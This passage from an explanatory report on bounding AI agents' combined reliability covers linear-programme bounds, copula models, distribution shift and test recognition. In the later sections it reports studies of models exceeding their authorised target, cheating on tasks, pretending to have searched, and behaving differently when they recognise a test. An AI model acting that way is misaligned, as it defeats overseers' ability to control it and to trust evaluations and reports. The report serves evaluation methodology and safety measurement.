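Repeated runs of one model suggest that much of the positive association arises because some tasks are easy for that model and others are beyond it. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models 25 banking tasks, eight times each. Opus passed six tasks (24 per cent) on all eight attempts and eight tasks (32 per cent) on none. The published counts imply an overall pass rate of about 0.42 for Opus. If attempts were independent at that rate, multiplication would predict eight passes on 0.1 per cent of tasks and eight failures on 1.3 per cent. All four models had far more tasks without a single pass than multiplication predicts.

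Independence may hold much better once the task is fixed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether certain questions tended to come out right or wrong together across repeated passes through a benchmark. He detected no such pattern within one model when each answer was a separate random draw, but one appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

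This suggests a better way to multiply. The team can run the assistant several times on each request, estimate the rates for A, B and C on that request, multiply them, and average the products over all requests. This method accounts for requests that are difficult in every respect, but it still assumes that A, B and C are independent within a single conversation. Ali's results don't show that they are, and an early misunderstanding could easily spoil both the task and the report.

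### Bounding the result for four agents

Bounds need no such assumption, but they can be too wide to help. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 717 missions with four agents, all running the same model. They scored every agent on every mission, so they knew how often all four succeeded (0.5328) and could compare the bounds with that rate.

| Rates given to the programme | Interval with the rates taken as exact | Certified floor | Upper limit allowing for sampling error |
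|---|---|---|---|
| 4 separate rates and 6 pairs | [0.5077, 0.5565] | 0.2455 | 0.6087 |
| The same, and 4 triples | [0.5272, 0.5342] | 0.4116 | 0.5955 |

Adding the triples narrowed the exact interval by 86 per cent, from a width of 0.049 to 0.007. Four agents have 16 cells. The 14 rates, plus the condition that the cells add up to 1, give 15 equations, so only one number remains free, as with three properties and all their pairs.

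The triples also raised the certified floor, the lower limit that allows for sampling error, by about 17 percentage points. The floor is still well below the observed 0.5328, mostly because the confidence box is very conservative.

This is a favourable test for bounds because the 14 rates came from one set of missions and so couldn't contradict one another. Most teams that have measured every triple also have the count for all four. Here that count, 382 joint successes in 717 missions, directly gives a 95 per cent lower limit of about 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the programme. The experiment shows how much triples can add when the full combination is missing, but separate samples for each rate would give less tidy results.

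### Fitting a model and losing the guarantee

A fitted model turns the same rates into one estimate by assuming a form for the dependence between components. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives each component a hidden score that is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, both normally distributed. The component succeeds if its score passes a threshold. Fitting sets the thresholds to match the separate rates and the weight of the shared part to match how often pairs succeed together.

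Bhardwaj and colleagues construct an example with three components that each succeed with probability 0.6, while every pair succeeds together with probability 0.465. Two joint distributions with these rates are:

| Components that succeed | Gaussian model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.392 | 0.330 |
| Exactly two | 0.219 | 0.404 |
| Exactly one | 0.185 | 0 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.265 |

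The alternative is the distribution the linear programme finds when minimising the first row. No amount of data on single components and pairs can distinguish it from the Gaussian model. If the alternative is true, the fitted model will still converge on 0.392, which is 0.062 too high.

Subtracting a safety margin for sampling error does not turn the estimate into a guarantee. The margin halves whenever the number of missions quadruples, while the error of 0.062 stays the same. With enough missions, the margin becomes smaller than the error, and the supposed lower bound exceeds the true value.

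A simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how quickly this happens. They generated 200 data sets for each number of missions and recorded how often the floor was at or below the true rate, as it should be about 95 per cent of the time.

| Missions | Fitted model's floor, alternative true | Fitted model's floor, Gaussian model true | Linear programme's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
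| 500 | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% | 100% |

The third column is the control, which shows that the statistical procedure works when the model is right, so the collapse in the second column comes from using the wrong model. An earlier version of the paper claimed a collapse using data from the Gaussian model itself, where none can occur, and a later version openly corrects the mistake.

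### What the modeller can answer

A modeller can fairly object that an optimiser selected the alternative as a worst case. It has no missions where exactly one component succeeds, which would be strange for ordinary tasks of varying difficulty. The simulation shows that a fitted model can fail without warning, but not how often real systems come close to such a case.

The objection has more force when the team wants a best estimate. A floor of 0.41 is a poor estimate for agents that succeed together 53 per cent of the time. Fitted models can also predict combinations for which there is no joint data, as Harada and colleagues showed with combinations of rules their model hadn't seen. Its predictions were much less reliable far beyond the data. The simple model's average error for ten rules was 0.03 when they fitted it to outputs with up to nine rules, but 0.15 when they fitted it to outputs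 with up to five.

Josef Chen gave the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 real AI models that no optimiser had selected. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. He then fitted three statistical models of dependence to how often individual models failed and how often pairs failed together.

| Source | All 67 models wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula with one shared factor | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair | 2.3% |
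| Clayton copula, which allows more joint failure in extreme cases | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

All three statistical models predict half the observed rate or less. Chen attributes this to a few problems that defeat every AI model but barely affect the correlations between pairs. Only 17 problems defeated every AI model, so the rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A wrong answer key or a grading fault would also make every AI model fail. But Chen found a similar shortfall on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

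In his results, fitted models were more accurate with few components. The one-factor model is exact for two models by construction, and its error grew steadily as he added more. For three or four properties, the error may be modest. The linear programme can also bound the error. If the account assistant's six rates are exact, the fitted estimate of 0.687 can't be wrong by more than 0.033, because the interval ends at 0.72. A team could report the interval as the guarantee and the fitted figure as its best guess. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly publish the model's floor as a diagnostic without certifying it.

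The choice of model matters most for rare joint failures. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives an example in which each attempt fails 5.5 per cent of the time and the correlation between attempts is 0.12. Suppose a system takes a majority vote over a very large number of attempts. If the attempts are independent except for a shared shock that makes them all fail, the vote fails 0.7 per cent of the time. Under other models with the same failure rate and correlation, the vote can fail up to 3.1 per cent of the time.

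An engineer who can't choose between models can try a range of assumptions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assumes that a certain fraction of the strongest agent's failures have a cause that makes all three agents fail, and that the rest are independent. Trying several values for that fraction shows how quickly the benefit of extra agents disappears as it rises. The resulting range isn't a bound, because it depends on which values the engineer considers plausible.

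### Scoring everything in the same episodes

Joint scoring avoids the dependence problem, and Josef Chen recommends it for measuring how often a whole group of models fails. It also takes far fewer conversations, since about 80, each scored for A, B and C, would give an interval for "A and B and C" roughly as narrow as the one from the 3,000 conversations in the six tests.

Eighty conversations are too few to rule out rare combinations. If the bad cell never appears among them, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its rate is still almost 4 per cent. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, the team would need about 300 conversations with no cases.

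Wrong verdicts are still a problem because the errors can add up, as they can with pair verdicts. A judge that errs on each of the three properties in 3 per cent of conversations could misjudge the combination in up to 9 per cent. An AI judge that scores all three properties at once may also mark down a clumsy transcript on every one, which would make the failures look more closely associated than they are.

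A joint count applies only to the test conditions that produced it. Chen gave a group of models the same 79 science questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 questions. Five AI judges graded the written answers, while code graded the multiple-choice ones, so a little of the difference may come from the grading. But guessing alone makes it unlikely that a large group of models will all miss a multiple-choice question, and models that write their own answers have no options to guess from.

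## Pass rates gathered on different tasks, model versions or conditions

A linear programme depends on matching test conditions even more than a joint count does. Hailperin's equations all use the same eight cells, so they can be combined only if all six rates come from one joint distribution. If the team tested A on one version of the assistant and "A and B" on another, cell 1 stands for a different quantity in each equation.

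### How the conditions come to differ

A rate can change greatly from one model version to the next. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores generally can't be compared directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It also says that error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent average traffic, since OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly.

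Even one line in the prompt can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small and openly tentative experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task that invites cheating, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. A correction worked out on Fable 5.1 would therefore have been useless for Fable 5.2. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues more generally that a benchmark supports a claim about a system's capability only if someone has validated the benchmark for that system.

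Tools can cause large errors in forecasts of rare outcomes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.4 to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. They forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns it would use its browser as a calculator but act as if it had searched. The real figure was 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

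The programme catches such mismatches only if the rates contradict each other, and they often don't. Suppose the team ran the three separate tests on an old version of the assistant and the three pair tests on an update, and got the six familiar rates. The programme has a solution and returns [0.67, 0.72]. But the update could have these cells:

- all three properties: 0.635
- A and B only: 0.165
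- A and C only: 0.115
- B and C only: 0.085

These reproduce all three pair rates. The update's separate rates would be 0.915, 0.885 and 0.835, slightly better than the old version's, but nobody measured them. If the properties were independent in the old version, it did everything right in 61.2 per cent of episodes, and the interval contains neither version's true rate.

### Two allowances of 0.05

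A team that can't make the conditions identical can allow for a limited difference. The usual measure is total variation distance. If the cells have probabilities pⱼ in the tests and qⱼ in use, the distance is

TV = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any combined property. It is also the smallest share of episodes that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

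Suppose all six tests shared one setting, and actual use differs from that setting by at most 0.05. In the tests, the rate t for "A and B and C" is between 0.67 and 0.72. In use it can be at most 0.05 lower or higher, so it lies in [0.62, 0.77]. Both ends are possible, because the 5 per cent of episodes that change could all leave cell 1 or all enter it.

Now suppose each test had its own setting, so that each of the six rates may differ from the rate in use by 0.05, independently of the others. The calculation is then the same as for wrong verdicts in up to 5 per cent of episodes per test. The upper end is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, and the certificate based on the three pair rates gives

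t ≥ (0.75 + 0.67 + 0.70 − 1) / 2 = 0.56

An assistant can reach the lower bound of 0.56 by having all three properties in 56 per cent of episodes, only A and B in 19 per cent, only A and C in 14 per cent, and only B and C in 11 per cent. Its separate rates for A, B and C are then 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81, each within 0.05 of the measured rate. The interval for the combined rate is therefore [0.56, 0.77]. With 500 episodes per test, sampling error widens it to about [0.48, 0.82].

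Another allowance limits how much more common any kind of episode can be in use than in the tests. If no kind is more than k times as common, a combined property with probability p in the tests has a probability of at most kp in use. Its absence likewise has a probability of at most k(1 − p), so the property has a probability of at least 1 − k(1 − p). With k = 1.1, the assistant does everything right in at least 1 − 1.1 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64 and at most 1.1 × 0.72 ≈ 0.79 of episodes.

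| Allowance | A and B and C | B without A and without C |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.67, 0.72] | [0, 0.05] |
| Use within 0.05 of one common test setting | [0.62, 0.77] | [0, 0.10] |
| Each of the six rates off by up to 0.05 | [0.56, 0.77] | [0, 0.15] |
| No kind of episode more than 1.1 times as common in use | [0.64, 0.79] | [0, 0.055] |
| No kind of episode more than twice as common in use | [0.34, 1] | [0, 0.10] |

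The ratio suits rare outcomes such as the bad cell, because it scales with their probability. But it can't cover requests that never occurred in the tests, because the ratio for them is infinite. Total variation can cover these requests. If they make up 4 per cent of use and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.04.

### Evidence for an allowance

The pass rates don't show how far use differs from the tests. Even if the team measured all six rates again in use and got identical results, it could not conclude that the distance was zero or even small. Distributions I and II from the start of the example have the same six rates, but they differ by 0.03 in every cell, so the distance between them is 0.12. If a rate did differ in use, the distance would be at least as large as that difference.

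A known mix of requests is better evidence. Suppose refunds, address changes and password resets make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the tests but 45, 33 and 22 per cent of use. If the assistant behaves the same way within each type, the total variation distance is at most 0.05, and no type is more than 1.1 times as common in use as in the tests. Both allowances then hold, and together they give the interval [0.64, 0.77].

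To support an allowance for each rate, the teams can share anchor tasks, a set of requests that every team runs in its own set-up. If the test of "A and B" passes 80 per cent of the anchors in one set-up and 77 per cent in another, the set-ups differ by about 0.03 on that rate, apart from sampling error. Anchors show differences in tools, prompts and scoring, but not differences between the teams' other tasks. A study led by the University of Cambridge might help there. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study uses an "ability profile" to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks, though such an estimate can't serve as a guaranteed limit.

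When the model version changes, the team can run the same six tests on both versions and use the differences. It should also repeat the tests while the version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates within one deployment was larger than the typical change between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment.

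Monitored use gives the most direct evidence. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its behaviour after release, and separated errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by changes in users' conversations. With a perfect simulated environment, the forecasts would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. That supports a ratio for the behaviours they tracked, but not for every kind of episode.

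Outsiders usually lack such data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a common starting point. WildChat predicted real rates to within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the others. The account assistant works with tools, so a chat collection would probably be a poor starting point for it.

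Partial monitoring can also tighten the bound. If the company's access logs show that the assistant follows the policy in exactly 90 per cent of real conversations, the bad cell can't exceed 0.10 in use, compared with 0.15 when every rate may be off by 0.05. Adversarial audits are less suitable for this because, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports, their results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

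### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from ordinary test sets as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations.

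These figures measure what a model can tell when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model noticed during the task. Noticing also doesn't always change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 5 of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 per cent between the two conditions.

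Where behaviour does change, the direction varies. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models performed on a test of respecting warnings and in similar cases from real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. The models' interpretation of the test mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they identified its purpose correctly, but in 22.8 per cent where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, but gaps of this size would make an allowance of 0.05 far too small.

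Anthropic found some evidence in the other direction. When it suppressed the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misuse increased modestly, according to a passage from its report quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged in its audit that test recognition had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

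More test episodes can't remove the gap. Suppose the account assistant takes 70 per cent of test conversations and 10 per cent of real ones for tests. It does everything right in 74 per cent of the conversations that it takes for tests and 64 per cent of the others. The rates are then

- in the tests: 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.71
- in use: 0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.64 = 0.65

The gap is (0.70 − 0.10) × (0.74 − 0.64) = 0.06, and it doesn't depend on the number of conversations. Running more tests only makes the 0.71 figure more precise. If the team knows the two recognition rates but not how recognition affects behaviour, the total variation distance could be as large as 0.60, which widens the interval from [0.67, 0.72] to [0.07, 1].

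The gap may even differ among the six tests. A conversation that probes the access policy may look like a security test, while one that measures task completion looks like ordinary work. The team then needs the wider allowance, with a separate error for each rate.

### When tests can certify several environments

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a limited number of tests can establish a model's performance in several environments at once. Each environment is a known distribution of tasks, and the model responds to a given task the same way in all of them. If the environments have nothing in common, an evaluator has to test each one separately, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments.

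Overlap reduces this cost. The team draws tasks from a single distribution q and weights each result by p/q, where p is how common that task is in the environment of interest. The loss of precision depends on the χ² divergence, the average over q of (p/q − 1)². Wu and colleagues choose q to make the largest divergence from any environment as small as possible, and call this smallest value V. To estimate the performance in all m environments to within ε, with error probability δ, it is enough to run a number of tests proportional to

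(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

They also prove that tests drawn from a fixed q can't avoid the dependence on V, provided no environment gives very rare tasks vastly more weight than q does.

In the example with three types of request, the team would weight refunds by 0.9 and the other two types by 1.1. The divergence is only 0.01, so correcting for the new mix loses almost no precision. Reweighting is better than an allowance, but the team must know the new mix and have recorded the request type with each verdict.

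If the team scores A, B and C in the same conversations, the theorem applies directly to the rate of "A and B and C". With only the six tests, the theorem applies to each pass rate, and the team must then solve Hailperin's programme separately for each environment. Overlap lets the team estimate the six rates with less testing, but it gives no information about how the three properties occur together, so it can't make the interval narrower than it would be if the six rates were known exactly.

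The condition fails if use contains requests that q never produces. It also fails if every test conversation contains a cue that no real conversation has, because the test and real inputs then don't overlap at all. No weighting of the test results can show what the model does without the cue.

### Rules that must always hold

Wu and colleagues' second main result concerns claims that a model follows a rule on every input, or fails on at most a certain number. Suppose a model has 2³⁰ possible inputs, about a billion, and either never fails or fails on one input chosen at random. If there is a failure, an evaluator who tests a quarter of all inputs, about 268 million, still misses it with probability 3/4. The evaluator then sees only passes, just as with a model that never fails.

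The theorem extends this to larger numbers of failures. With n-bit inputs, no evaluator can reliably count the failures to within M if the number of tests times (2M + 1) is at most 2ⁿ⁻². The proof uses a model that fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. Even a small logical circuit can fail on exactly such a block, so limiting the model's size doesn't help. Wu and colleagues prove this for circuits and expect something similar for language models, but don't prove it. They give an exception for models known to compute a parity function. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it.

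The result doesn't undermine the interval for "A and B and C", because the interval bounds a share of episodes, and one failure among a billion equally likely inputs hardly changes that share. But the interval can't show that the assistant always has all three properties, or that it never lands in the bad cell. Even with a certified floor of 0.999, about a million of the billion inputs could fail. An attacker who found one could send it repeatedly, and the total variation distance between the tests and the attacker's conversations would then be close to 1.
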